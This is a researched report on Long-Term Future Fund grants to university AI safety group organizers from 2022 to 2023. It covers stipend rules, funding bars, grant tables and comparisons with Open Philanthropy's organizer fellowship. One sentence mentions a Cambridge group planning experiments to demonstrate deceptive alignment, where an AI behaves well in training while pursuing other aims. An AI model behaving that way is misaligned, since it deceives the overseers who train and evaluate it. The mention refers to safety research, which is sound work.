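# Long-Term Future Fund grants to university AI safety group organizers, 2022–2023

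## What is the Long-Term Future Fund, and how did it decide what to pay people?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants, mostly to individuals, for work on reducing catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI. Its public record for 2022 and 2023 lists only a few small grants for organizing AI safety groups at or around universities. Student organizers got most of their funding in those years from other sources, chiefly a separate programme at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that also funded the LTFF.

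The Long-Term Future Fund was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, where their money and working lives will do the most good. It was run by EA Funds, which started in 2017. Donors give to a fund, and the fund's managers choose who gets the money. In 2022 EA Funds had three other funds, covering animal welfare, global health and development, and the movement's own infrastructure. The four funds together gave out more than $35 million that year, according to EA Funds.

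The LTFF gave out its share of this money in many small grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a payout report, the fund's public account of its grants over a period. It lists awards from $745, for a participant in a machine-learning safety programme, to $401,537, for salaries and overheads at an AI governance research group. Most went to AI safety, but some funded pandemic research, forecasting and a science fiction novel.

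The fund is closing, as Caleb Parikh, its last head, announced in August 2026 in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) puts its final grant round in late 2026. The Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team, has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund.

### What the groups do

A university AI safety group is a student-run club that introduces other students to the risks of advanced AI and helps some of them into research or policy work. A common activity is the introductory fellowship, a usually unpaid program in which small groups meet for several weeks to discuss assigned readings with a facilitator. Reading groups are less structured and often suit people who already know the basics. At hackathons, teams typically spend a weekend building or testing something.

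Some groups also do research. The Cambridge AI Safety group, listed in Bergal and colleagues' table for January 2023, was planning experiments to demonstrate deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Whatever the programme, an organizer, paid or unpaid, has to recruit participants, find facilitators, book rooms and order food every week in term time.

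### From application to payment

Anyone could apply to the LTFF at any time by submitting a form. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced three fixed rounds a year with this rolling system, and in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) she calls it the biggest change of the period. When EA Funds announced rolling applications, it listed local groups, student scholarships and career exploration among the things it would fund. The announcement covered both the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, so it doesn't show which of the two expected applications from student clubs.

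The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, known as the principal investigator, who weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the application succeeded if the average cleared the funding bar, the minimum score required at the time. Linchuan Zhang and Parikh described this system in a 2023 Long-Term Future Fund post about what an extra donation would buy. They added that the scores were precise only near the bar, because managers were mostly trying to judge whether a grant would clear it and took less care over the exact number when the answer was obvious.

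Fund managers had other jobs and generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. Bergal writes that by 2023 most applications were reviewed by just one manager, with the chair giving a second opinion, and that the fund's culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". A student's application could therefore depend largely on one person's view of student groups.

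When several managers assessed an application and disagreed, the fund tended to side with the enthusiastic ones. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the payout report that followed Bergal's, describes a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites and other online infrastructure. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers doubted that it met the bar. The managers voted, and it passed. The fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that the occasional big success would come from such bets.

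After a project passed, the principal investigator adjusted the applicant's budget figures in light of the market rate for similar work. Bergal, as chair, and Parikh, as director of EA Funds, then checked the size of the grant. There was probably a legal check as well. *Our grantmaking process*, from the ARM Fund, a sibling fund with some of the same managers, describes how reviewers check approved grants for problems under charity law before applicants hear the result.

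Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. Bergal reports a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history and apologizes to applicants for the fund's unreliability, particularly after late 2022. These waits were a nuisance for researchers planning a year's work, and students who needed an answer before term began could easily have run out of time.

The fund then paid the grant and usually reported it publicly. Applicants could opt out of a public report, so the record is incomplete. Bergal and colleagues explain their reasoning for fewer than twenty grants. The rest get one line each in a table, with the grantee's name, a short description of the purpose, the amount and the month of the decision. Bergal had stopped requiring long write-ups because the managers were struggling to keep up with applications. This gave them more time to make grants,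 but outsiders can learn much less from the record about why the fund paid for something.

### The 70% rule of thumb

In an appendix that the fund's lawyers had asked for, Parikh explained how the fund set stipends (payments for a person's time). A common rule of thumb, especially for new and unproven grantees, was to offer roughly 70% of what the person would earn in industry.

In practice, the manager used this to check the applicant's request. The manager estimated the industry wage for similar work in the place where the grantee would do it, then compared 70% of that wage with the request. If the two were close, the fund paid what the applicant had asked for. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, taking the applicant's track record into account. The manager was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so people who underpriced their time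 could easily end up with the lower sum.

For example, suppose a student wants to run an introductory fellowship over a 12-week term, expects to spend 10 hours a week on it, and lives where similar work pays $30 an hour. The 120 hours are worth $3,600 at the market rate, and 70% of that is $2,520. The fund would grant a request for $2,500 in full, might reduce one for $3,600, and would quite possibly not raise one for $1,500.

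Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, used the same anchor and explained why in a write-up of a year-long research stipend. Habryka argued that if the fund pays far too little, talented people take industry jobs instead, and if it pays too well, it attracts applicants who expect light supervision and think they can get away without showing much progress. Habryka also thought that self-employed people should generally get 20 to 40% more to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration, but did not explain how that fits with the 30% discount. If the increase is applied after the discount, the invented organizer receives between $3,024 and $3,528, which is 2 to 16% below the market wage.

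All of this reasoning concerns researchers. Parikh argues that many grantees could easily find jobs in big technology companies or finance, and that some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. A grant comes without health insurance or an office, and often with less security. Parikh also generally expected grantees to work full-time. Very little of this applies to a second-year student who runs a club for ten hours a week, and Bergal and colleagues do not say whether managers applied the 70% figure to organizers.

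The industry equivalent of the job is also unclear. Events coordinators, teaching assistants and junior programmers earn different wages, and a computer science student might do any of the three jobs. Which job is used for comparison could change the stipend by more than the 30% discount does.

Readers can't easily work out hourly rates from the published amounts, because the table gives hours for only two grants. One paid $4,500 for 300 hours of a research assistant's time on a survey of bioethicists, or $15 an hour. The other paid $1,200 for 40 hours of work to finish a paper on governing AI through computing power, or $30 an hour if the 40 hours are the total. Both were for research, so they aren't direct evidence of organizers' pay, but they make a single flat rate unlikely.

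### A higher bar in 2023

An applicant's chances of getting any money fell by about half between the two payout reports. The grant counts and totals in the table cover only what the fund paid out. It had recommended somewhat more, $13.0 million in the first period and $6.29 million in the second. A desk rejection is a refusal without a full evaluation.

| | Bergal and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
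|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to April 2023 (16 months) | May 2023 to March 2024 (11 months) |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Average grant | about $37,200 | about $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The average grant size hardly changed, but the fund made fewer grants, about 13 a month, down from 20. Demand explains part of this drop. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. But the later acceptance rate is based on 825 applications over 11 months, or 75 a month, so demand had if anything eased. The change in the fund's bar for approving applications was bigger.

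Until November 2022, an application needed an average score of 2.0. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the same causes, collapsed that month, and the LTFF raised its bar to 2.5 in response to the general fall in funding. Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new bar. The estimate assumes that managers scored consistently over time, which outsiders can't verify. But the grants in question scored between 2.0 and 2.5, close to the old bar, where managers took the most care.

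Then the fund began to run short of money. It had spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, roughly one month's grants. It was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022. The managers put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar, expecting to make several of them once they had raised more money. The bar went up again during the summer, to 2.9.

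Habryka wondered at this point whether the fund should cut stipends substantially, which would lose some talented people but let the fund survive such shocks. He had not reached a view. The average grant stayed steady, which suggests that the shortage mainly reduced the number of grants, though a change in the mix of projects could hide a cut in pay.

The funding shortage eased fairly quickly. By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which matching money from Open Philanthropy raised to $3.3 million. Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), judged that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months. The bar for grants peaked at about that time. By the spring of 2024 it had fallen to around its early 2023 level, according to Zhang and colleagues.

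Students were among the applicants most affected by these changes in the bar. In the 2023 Long-Term Future Fund post, Zhang describes a typical borderline application, in which a late-stage undergraduate or recent graduate of a well-known university wants a grant to do independent research or take an introductory AI safety course. The applicant has shown some interest, perhaps by joining a local group or a reading group on existential risk, and has above-average ability but nothing exceptional to point to. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have landed just above the bar of 2.0 and a little below the bar of 2.5, so the same student with the same plan could have expected to be funded in October 2022 but rejected in December.

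Those applicants wanted money to study or do research, and had at most attended a group. Fewer people seem to have applied for money to run one. To show donors what their money would fund, Zhang and Parikh randomly selected real applications from a six-month period and blended them into 20 fictional grants. These ranged from grants they would make even if the fund had almost no money to ones below any bar it had ever used. None of the 20 pays anyone to organize a student group. A sample that small could miss a minor category, but it would probably have included student organizing if that had been a large part of what people asked the LTFF to fund in 2023.

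## Which grants went to people organizing university AI safety groups, and how much were they?

In 2022 and 2023, the LTFF made two public grants, totaling $22,000, mainly for organizing AI safety groups like those at universities. Six others, totaling $52,140, paid for some organizing alongside study or research, or for events that may have had no link to a university. The eight grants made up about 0.4% of the $17.5 million the fund paid out from January 2022 to March 2024.

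Neither payout report has a category for student groups, so these totals depend on how one sorts the entries. The table below uses Bergal and colleagues' report for grants up to April 2023 and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report for later ones. A grant is a clear case if most of its description is about setting up or running groups, reading groups, introductory courses or hackathons for newcomers. It is a partial case if it mainly funds study or research and organizing is a smaller part, or if its description mentions gatherings or events without tying them to a university or to newcomers.

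| Case | Grantee | Stated purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Jonas Hallgren | Four-month stipend to set up AI safety groups covering three Swedish universities, with a retreat to follow | $10,000 | October 2022 |
| Clear | Benjamin Sturgeon | Four-month stipend for research and field-building in South Africa, with reading groups, research projects and hackathons | $12,000 | June 2023 |
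| Partial | Neil Crawford | A year of gatherings to discuss AI safety | $10,000 | May 2022 |
| Partial | Francis Rhys Ward | PhD at Imperial College London, including research and community building | $6,350 | June 2022 |
| Partial | Francis Rhys Ward | PhD support, again including community building | $2,305 | January 2023 |
| Partial | Iván Godoy | Six months of full-time study and research, and starting a MIRIx group in Buenos Aires | $6,000 | April 2023 |
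| Partial | Alex Infanger | Three months of study and research, and running an online introductory course for Successif | $19,200 | May 2023 |
| Partial | Francis Rhys Ward | Academic and technical AI safety community events in London | $8,285 | October 2023 |

Field-building means bringing people into a research field rather than doing the research. MIRIx groups are independent local groups that work on problems posed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in Berkeley. Successif advises professionals who want to move into AI safety.

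Hallgren's grant is the only one of the eight that is explicitly for university groups. Including Sturgeon's is a judgement call, because its description starts with independent research and names no university. Most of the description, though, concerns work with AI Safety Hub, which also ran summer research labs, on activities typical of student groups. A stricter reader could count it as a partial case, which would leave Hallgren's $10,000 grant as the only clear one.

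It is unclear from the grant descriptions whether Hallgren and Sturgeon were undergraduates, recent graduates or people with jobs, which matters for any argument about paying students. There is also no mention of an introductory fellowship at a university in either report's public entries. The closest is Infanger's online course, which used AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading curriculum that many student groups also used, but its participants were to come through Successif.

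Probably much less than the full $52,140 for the partial cases went to organizing. Infanger's grant makes up more than a third of that total, and its description puts learning PyTorch, a machine learning library, ahead of the course. Ward's two PhD grants don't separate community building from research. The London events and Crawford's gatherings are purely for bringing people together, but their descriptions don't show whether students came.

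### How reliable the descriptions are

Zhang and colleagues explain that the purposes in their table are usually short descriptions applicants wrote when they applied, which fund managers occasionally adjusted. Someone who planned to spend two days a week on research and one evening on a student club might well have described only the research. The hundreds of people with stipends for study or research could therefore include a few more organizers, though the fund would have been paying them mostly for the study or research.

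The wording can also make other work look like research. Bergal and colleagues call Hallgren's grant a "research stipend", although its description mentions no research and it is the clearest grant for university groups in either report. They use the same phrase for a $10,000 grant to Carson Jones, who was to help alignment researchers through one-to-one conversations.

The amounts aren't always certain either. Bergal and colleagues list Solomon Sia's work on prediction market regulation at $138,000 in their table but $71,000 in the write-up. They list a retreat for alignment contest winners at $72,000 in the table and $54,543 in its write-up. They also include some awards that the fund had approved but not yet paid. None of the eight grants in the table above has a write-up to compare it with, so $10,000 and $12,000 are best read as the sums awarded, which may differ somewhat from what Hallgren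 and Sturgeon received. The 0.4% is uncertain for the same reason, because it is awards divided by payouts.

### What the organizers earned

Hallgren's grant works out to $2,500 a month and Sturgeon's to $3,000. Hallgren's rate may include some of the retreat's cost, in which case the pay for Hallgren's own time was lower.

Hallgren's monthly rate was low for the fund. Thirteen of the grants that Bergal and colleagues list for October 2022 have a stated length, and they range from about $2,500 to about $9,200 a month. Hallgren's grant and one for learning machine-learning engineering were the two lowest. Four months earlier, the fund had awarded Hallgren $14,600, or nearly $4,900 a month, for three months' work on a course to teach new researchers to distil papers. That course was for people already doing AI safety theory, and the managers may have valued it more. Hallgren may also have asked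 for less the second time, or planned to work fewer hours.

Of the ten June 2023 grants with a stated length in the table from Zhang and colleagues, five paid less per month than Sturgeon's and four paid more. Monthly amounts ranged from $250 to about $10,500. The lowest were modest scholarships for people teaching themselves about alignment, so Sturgeon's place in the middle doesn't indicate high pay.

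Other people who built communities or taught newcomers received $1,000 to $6,400 a month. Godoy received the least, for full-time work in Buenos Aires, and Infanger received the most. Wyatt Tessari received about $5,700 a month in early 2023 to connect and expand the AI safety and governance community in Canada. This seems the best comparison for pay because nearly the whole job was organizing. In December 2023 the fund gave Brian Tan $61,460 for WhiteBox Research to pilot a training program in Manila. The grant covered nine months with the equivalent of 1.9 full-time staff, or about $3,600 a month per full-time staff member if all of it went on pay.

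The fund judged stipends against local wages, which could explain some of this spread, but differences in hours could explain even more. If Hallgren worked full-time, $2,500 a month would be a little over $14 an hour, but at ten hours a week it would be about $58. Sturgeon's rate would be about $17 an hour full-time and $69 at ten hours a week. Neither description gives hours, so the monthly figures don't show whether the fund paid organizers well or badly.

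### Grants that came close

The largest grant that narrowly falls outside this category was $60,000 to Julia Karbing in June 2022 for paid internships in which promising Oxford students would try supervised AI safety research. It was almost three times the size of the two clear cases combined, and it was clearly meant to bring university students into the field. It doesn't count here because the money paid for students to do research, and the grant description doesn't mention a club, a reading group or anyone organizing one.

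Several other grants don't count for the same reason. The fund awarded $134,532 for students' stipends at the 2022 summer residence of CHERI, a Swiss programme on existential risk. David Quarel received $5,613 towards the Cambridge AI Safety group's experiments, which were research rather than organizing. In February 2022 Oliver Zhang received $3,600 to run a mentorship programme in alignment theory with the researcher Evan Hubinger. This was organizing, but the programme was meant for people starting on research, and the grant description doesn't mention a university.

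Some organizers worked on a larger scale. Tessari's two grants for Canada total $104,000, more than the eight grants in the table combined, and Jérémy Perret received $24,800 for outreach and field-building in France. University groups may have benefited from both. Jingyi Wang received $2,100 for a tournament between colleges, but the students were forecasting, not studying AI safety. In January 2024, just after the period covered here, the fund gave the University of Hong Kong $33,000 for a workshop and to free Nathaniel Sharadin, a member of its staff, from undergraduate classes to teach AI safety on a new master's programme. Sharadin was teaching as an academic rather than organizing a student group.

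The most informative of the grants that nearly fit this category went to Gabriel Mukobi, who had started and led Stanford's AI alignment group. The fund awarded Mukobi $40,680, originally for nine months of tuition on a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, focusing on technical work that could support AI governance. Zhang and colleagues explain the decision at some length, giving a rare view of how fund managers regarded an organizer.

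The leadership Mukobi showed in running the group counted in the application's favour, as did a perfect undergraduate grade average, six graduate-level courses and internships on difficult alignment problems. Some managers had doubts about the proposed research, but they didn't consider this critical because the grant was meant to build Mukobi's skills and career. They were also unsure how much good funding master's degrees does in general.

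When deciding, the managers compared Mukobi with people who had barely qualified for funding after MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. They thought Mukobi was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at working out what was worth doing. They also saw a master's degree as less risky than independent research, because a university offers more company and mental health support, and Mukobi already knew Stanford. The degree would also help with a PhD or a job in policy. However, Mukobi might get less mentoring relevant to alignment than someone continuing from MATS.

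The managers treated organizing the group as part of Mukobi's record, much as an employer would. They were not paying for the group, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention further work on it as a condition or benefit of the grant. Running a group, even unpaid, could therefore have made an organizer a stronger applicant for research money later. This is only one case, and given Mukobi's grades and internships, the group may not have been decisive.

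Mukobi later reported spending more time on research and coursework instead of taking part-time jobs, and produced several publications. Mukobi applied to six PhD programmes and received offers from four. Mukobi finished the degree in March instead of June and so didn't need the whole grant.

A fairly generous definition of support for university groups would add Karbing's and Mukobi's grants to the eight, bringing the total to $174,820, or about 1% of the LTFF's publicly reported spending.

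### Hidden and anonymous grants

Bergal and colleagues count 52 grantees who opted out of a public report and received $1.41 million in total. Zhang and colleagues count 13, who received $529,819. Together, these grants come to about $1.94 million, or 11% of the money paid out over the two periods.

Both tables also contain anonymous entries, which give a purpose and an amount but no name. Zhang and colleagues count 25 anonymous grantees separately from the 13 who have no public report. Bergal and colleagues are less explicit, but their 52 missing grantees are almost certainly absent from the table altogether, rather than among its anonymous entries. The table's 69 anonymous rows total about $2.13 million, well over the $1.41 million that the 52 received. Bergal and colleagues also introduce the table as the rest of their grants, after mentioning the 52. The table has about 260 rows, and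 adding the 52 would make roughly 310, reasonably close to the 327 grants that the fund paid.

It is possible but implausible that all $1.94 million in hidden grants went to student organizers. If the hidden grants were like the public ones, about $9,000 of that would have gone to grants like the eight in the table. Students might want privacy more than other grantees do, since many don't yet know what career they want. But even if organizing were ten times as common among the hidden grants as among the public ones, the total would still be just under 1% of the fund's payouts.

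The reasons for anonymity are mostly unknown. The fund originally offered it to people with sensitive personal circumstances or, less often, to people whose research could be dangerous if widely known. Zhang suspected that some grantees now ask for it just because having a public funding source can be annoying, and so had become slightly less favourable to anonymous grants. At least one other fund manager disagreed.

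Three anonymous entries could conceivably involve a university group. In February 2022 the fund awarded $32,568 for "AI safety field-building", with no further detail. In May 2023 it gave $10,000 to an effective altruism group that wanted to make small, urgent grants. A month later someone received $14,000 for four months of learning to build organizations and communities, or $3,500 a month, which is close to Sturgeon's rate. Adding all three to the eight would raise the total to $130,708, or about 0.7% of payouts. But the May 2023 recipient would have been passing the money on, and the June grant was for a career change, so the case for counting either is weak.

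The fund may also have described field-building too vaguely even where it named the grantee. In a comment beneath the report by Zhang and colleagues, a reader asked why so few grants were for policy and advocacy. A representative of the fund replied that many grants would count as field-building in those areas, that the descriptions could make this clearer, and that the effective altruism "brand" made publicity difficult. The exchange concerned policy, but a student group would have had similar reasons to avoid the effective altruism label.

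EA Funds' *Grants Database* is the other public record of these grants. It lists 1,591 grants that EA Funds recommended between 2017 and 2025, across all its funds, and anyone can filter or download the list. Like the payout reports, it covers only public grants, so it does not help identify the 65 missing grantees. However, it does cover the EA Infrastructure Fund, where student groups could have applied instead and whose grants would not appear in the LTFF's payout reports.

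### What came of the groups

Neither payout report gives results for Hallgren's groups or Sturgeon's. Zhang and colleagues report outcomes for only some of the grants they highlighted, mainly papers, software and places on PhD programmes. A good reading group might produce none of these within a year. It would be more useful to know how many people came, how many stayed in the field and whether the group continued after its founder left, but the fund didn't publish these figures for any of the eight grants.

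At least one group in Sweden, AI Safety Gothenburg, fits the description. The Effective Altruism Forum lists it as a university group, and it offers educational programmes and collaborative projects on AI safety. It may be one of the groups Hallgren set up, or other people may have started it without money from the fund.

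## How did these grants relate to Open Philanthropy's funding of university groups?

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded university organizers directly and on a far larger scale than the LTFF did. Its University Organizer Fellowship awarded about $5.87 million from 2022 to early 2024, compared with the $22,000 in LTFF grants that were mainly for organizing groups. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy also supplied much of the LTFF's money, and Asya Bergal worked for both funders.

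### Shared money and staff

Open Philanthropy provided 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, not counting its support for operations. EA Funds said in August 2023 that Open Philanthropy had also covered the whole EA Funds operations budget over the previous year. Caleb Parikh put that budget at about $700,000 a year for all four funds.

Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, soon after becoming chair of the LTFF. Max Daniel, chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined the same Open Philanthropy team in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly met Parikh to give advice. Open Philanthropy employees who worked for EA Funds did so as volunteers.

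The fund also influenced Open Philanthropy. Bergal writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that reading the fund's applications showed her what people wanted to work on and led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to move faster and look into some areas sooner.

### The University Organizer Fellowship

In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel announced two Open Philanthropy fellowships, one of them specifically for people running university groups. Students and non-students could apply to work part-time or full-time on groups at almost any college or university in the world. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups, had run an earlier programme for organizers. Open Philanthropy accepted a wider range of groups, including ones on AI safety, existential risk, rationality and forecasting.

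Zabel had several reasons for funding groups outside effective altruism. Most people working on these risks had come to them through the movement's philosophy, but Zabel thought many others would not need a philosophical argument to want to prevent human extinction. Groups also seemed to do best when their organizers knew and cared about the subject. Good pay would also look less odd at an AI safety group, because people already associate the subject with the well-paid technology industry.

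Bergal looked for organizers who were open-minded and truth-seeking, understood their group's subject or knew what they didn't understand, and wouldn't put people off socially. She added that organizers should care about their group's aims after a reader pointed out the omission. She was wary of ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the ideas, and preferred a small core of members having serious discussions to constant recruitment. She was more lenient in places far from any existing community, where a group might be the first to introduce the ideas and a better organizer was unlikely to turn up soon.

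By the time of the announcement, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. Most grants were for 15 hours a week or less. Bergal encouraged anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester to consider applying, even if they would have done the work unpaid.

Open Philanthropy's later programme page set a minimum of ten hours over the semester. A group leader could request money for helpers working under ten hours a week, so that the helpers didn't need to submit their own applications. Groups could also get money for food, supplies and other expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Fellows could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject, for example by reading machine learning papers. The foundation aimed to answer within six weeks and generally didn't pay for work already done.

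Unlike the LTFF, Open Philanthropy published its pay rates. One undated page lists annual rates for full-time work, which were prorated for part-time organizers. A later page lists hourly rates for part-time organizers. The annual rates are probably from 2022, since readers of the announcement were asking about full-time equivalents. The table converts the annual rates to hourly pay, assuming 2,000 hours of work a year.

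| Organizer | Annual rate, full-time | Hourly equivalent | Later part-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US undergraduate | $45,000–80,000 | $22.50–40 | $21–27 |
| US non-undergraduate | $60,000–95,000 | $30–47.50 | $25–32 |
| UK undergraduate | £31,800–47,800 | £15.90–23.90 | £15–19 |
| UK non-undergraduate | £35,800–55,900 | £17.90–27.95 | £18–23 |

For American undergraduates, the bottom of the pay range hardly changed, while the top fell by about a third. An undergraduate working 15 hours a week at the later rate would have earned roughly $1,370 to $1,760 a month. Full-time organizers in the US typically started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to 25% more for work that needed technical expertise in AI or another field.

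The LTFF's grants to Jonas Hallgren and Benjamin Sturgeon, at $2,500 and $3,000 a month, fall between the part-time and full-time figures. But neither worked in the US, and Open Philanthropy adjusted its rates for the local cost of living, so it might have paid them less than a US-based organizer for the same hours.

### The Century Fellowship

The other fellowship, Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship, was for a few people early in their careers who wanted to work full-time on risks to the long-term future. The full-time requirement ruled out most undergraduates. Fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus money for travel, personal development and, in the US, health insurance. Those who supported student groups in the foundation's priority areas automatically got a further $100,000 a year for group expenses, nearly five times the LTFF's two clear organizing grants combined.

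The 2022 cohort received $1,889,027 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*. It lists eight people, one of whom was paid by another organization, so the other seven received an average of about $270,000 each. Some were researchers, but at least two were working with universities on AI safety. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was running programmes in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Olivia Jimenez had done outreach at technical universities and organized alignment workshops.

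Some people and projects appear in both funders' records. Julia Karbing received the LTFF grant for the Oxford internships and also used a Century Fellowship to start AI Safety Hub, the organization Sturgeon was to work with. Jimenez had been a guest manager at EA Funds.

Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications for the Century Fellowship in September 2023. It had concluded that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, nearly always made more sense, and said that changes in available funding were not the main reason for the closure.

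### How the totals compare

Open Philanthropy reports $5,873,322 for the University Organizer Fellowship, about 267 times the LTFF's $22,000. Counting all eight of the LTFF's clear and partial cases in full still gives a ratio of about 79 to one.

The periods differ slightly, because Open Philanthropy's total includes grants up to about April 2024, but the mix of groups affects the comparison much more. Open Philanthropy lists more than 100 places where it supported organizers but doesn't divide the money by type of group. Most entries give only the name of a university. Seven are explicitly effective altruism groups, and one, at Groningen in the Netherlands, is explicitly an AI safety group. Some of the money went to city groups, such as those in Munich and Albuquerque.

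The share of Open Philanthropy's $5.87 million that went to AI safety groups is unknown, but anything above about 0.4% would exceed the $22,000 from the LTFF's two clear grants. A tenth would be about $587,000, or 27 times the LTFF's amount.

### Did organizers simply apply elsewhere?

The LTFF probably made few organizing grants because student organizers applied to Open Philanthropy's programme for them instead. This is an inference, since neither funder has published figures on where organizers applied, but the directions applicants received support it.

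In August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund stopped accepting applications from university groups that were eligible for Open Philanthropy's fellowship, including AI safety groups. It referred organizers to the fellowship for pay or expenses, and to the Centre for Effective Altruism for expenses or help with a new group. The centre could pay some common costs within days. The Infrastructure Fund's managers were short of time, and thought student groups were influential enough to need a funder who could consider them more carefully. Bergal and Parikh, who checked the LTFF's grants, knew about the new arrangement because they had commented on the announcement before it was published.

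The Infrastructure Fund still accepted projects involving several universities, as well as city and national groups. Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship page also suggested the Infrastructure Fund to part-time student organizers, and it seems nobody updated the page after the change. Neither the page nor the announcement suggested the LTFF.

These directions are also evidence against the idea that the new fellowship took organizers away from the LTFF. Before August 2022, organizers could already apply to the Infrastructure Fund, which had accepted just under 85% of its university group applications. The LTFF made no grants that were clearly for organizing in the first half of 2022, and Hallgren's and Sturgeon's grants came after the fellowship had launched. Probably few organizers had ever seen the LTFF as the place to apply.

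Researchers had fewer alternatives to the LTFF than group organizers, who could apply to an Open Philanthropy programme with published rates. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), Bergal noted that Open Philanthropy had no open applications for direct AI safety research at the time. Someone who wanted to study interpretability for six months therefore had good reason to try the LTFF. This could account for much of the difference between the two funders' grants.

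Bergal also estimated that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. This low overlap is consistent with applicants choosing one funder over the other, but the estimate doesn't show whether university group organizers did so, because it covers all kinds of projects and leaves out lower-rated applicants.

Formal referrals explain very little of the relationship between these grants and Open Philanthropy's funding. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF referred only two grants to other funders between January 2022 and April 2023. Together they were worth $501,000, probably more than two student clubs would have needed. One fund manager said in Zhang's session that having a chair from Open Philanthropy had helped less than people might expect, because the foundation didn't want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked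 but couldn't afford. The fund was still working out how to share applications more systematically.

A few organizers had practical reasons to choose the LTFF anyway. Five of its eight clear and partial grants combined organizing with study or research, which would have been hard to do on a fellowship that allowed a tenth of paid time for learning. Hallgren's plan covered three universities and a retreat, so it may have looked more like a regional project than a student club.

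Geography is a less convincing reason, because the LTFF wasn't funding groups in countries that Open Philanthropy had missed. Open Philanthropy supported organizers at four Swedish universities, including Chalmers in Gothenburg, and at the University of Cape Town in South Africa, where Sturgeon was working, although it may have been funding effective altruism groups there.

### The 2023 separation

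EA Funds announced in August 2023 that it would become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Parikh wrote that both organizations had become more interested in the change after the collapse of FTX, whose Future Fund had been another large source of grants. The change would make small projects less dependent on one funder, and people might be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds would also feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy, and could support work that the foundation thought less promising.

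Bergal and Daniel agreed to step down as chairs. Parikh stopped meeting Zabel and chose a board member from outside Open Philanthropy instead. Future chairs were unlikely to be allowed to work at both organizations, though this wasn't a firm commitment. Other fund managers could still work at both.

Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match. For six months it would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million, and it made the same offer for the Infrastructure Fund. Zabel wanted the match to give more weight to the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and warned against reading it as a strong endorsement of the funds. Open Philanthropy wouldn't match the largest donors, since that could leave the funds dependent on the same few people.

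The match made the LTFF's income depend on whether other donors liked its work, but it didn't immediately make Open Philanthropy a smaller funder. Open Philanthropy gave two dollars for every dollar from other donors, so it supplied two-thirds of all matched money, above its 45% share in 2022. To receive the full $3.5 million, the LTFF had to raise $1.75 million from other donors. Parikh had expected it to raise only about $720,000 over six months without extra fundraising, but it had used the whole match by 21 December. The Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its match by then.

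Open Philanthropy separately records two grants to EA Funds, made after its May 2023 support and totalling $5,026,513, for operating expenses and for both funds to regrant. The total is close to what the two matches had reached by December, so these grants may have been the matching payments, but the grant record doesn't connect them to the matches.

For student organizers, Bergal's two jobs probably limited the LTFF's independence more than the money did. She helped set Open Philanthropy's standards for organizers, and by 2023 she was also giving a second opinion on most LTFF applications as the fund's chair. An organizer rejected by Open Philanthropy could apply to the LTFF and have the same person judge the plan again. Bergal warned applicants not to infer one funder's decision from the other's, but she presumably had the same view of what made a good organizer in both jobs.

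When the Infrastructure Fund sent university groups to Open Philanthropy, its managers expected that concentrating decisions there would make errors more correlated, so that if one funder overlooked a good applicant, another would be less likely to notice them. They thought the foundation's closer attention to student groups outweighed this drawback.

The LTFF had managers other than Bergal, and one of them wrote in Zhang's session of having "many disagreements with the funding decisions of Open Philanthropy". There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy blocked or requested any particular LTFF grant. An organizer could therefore have got a different answer from the LTFF than from Open Philanthropy, especially if Bergal was not the main evaluator.

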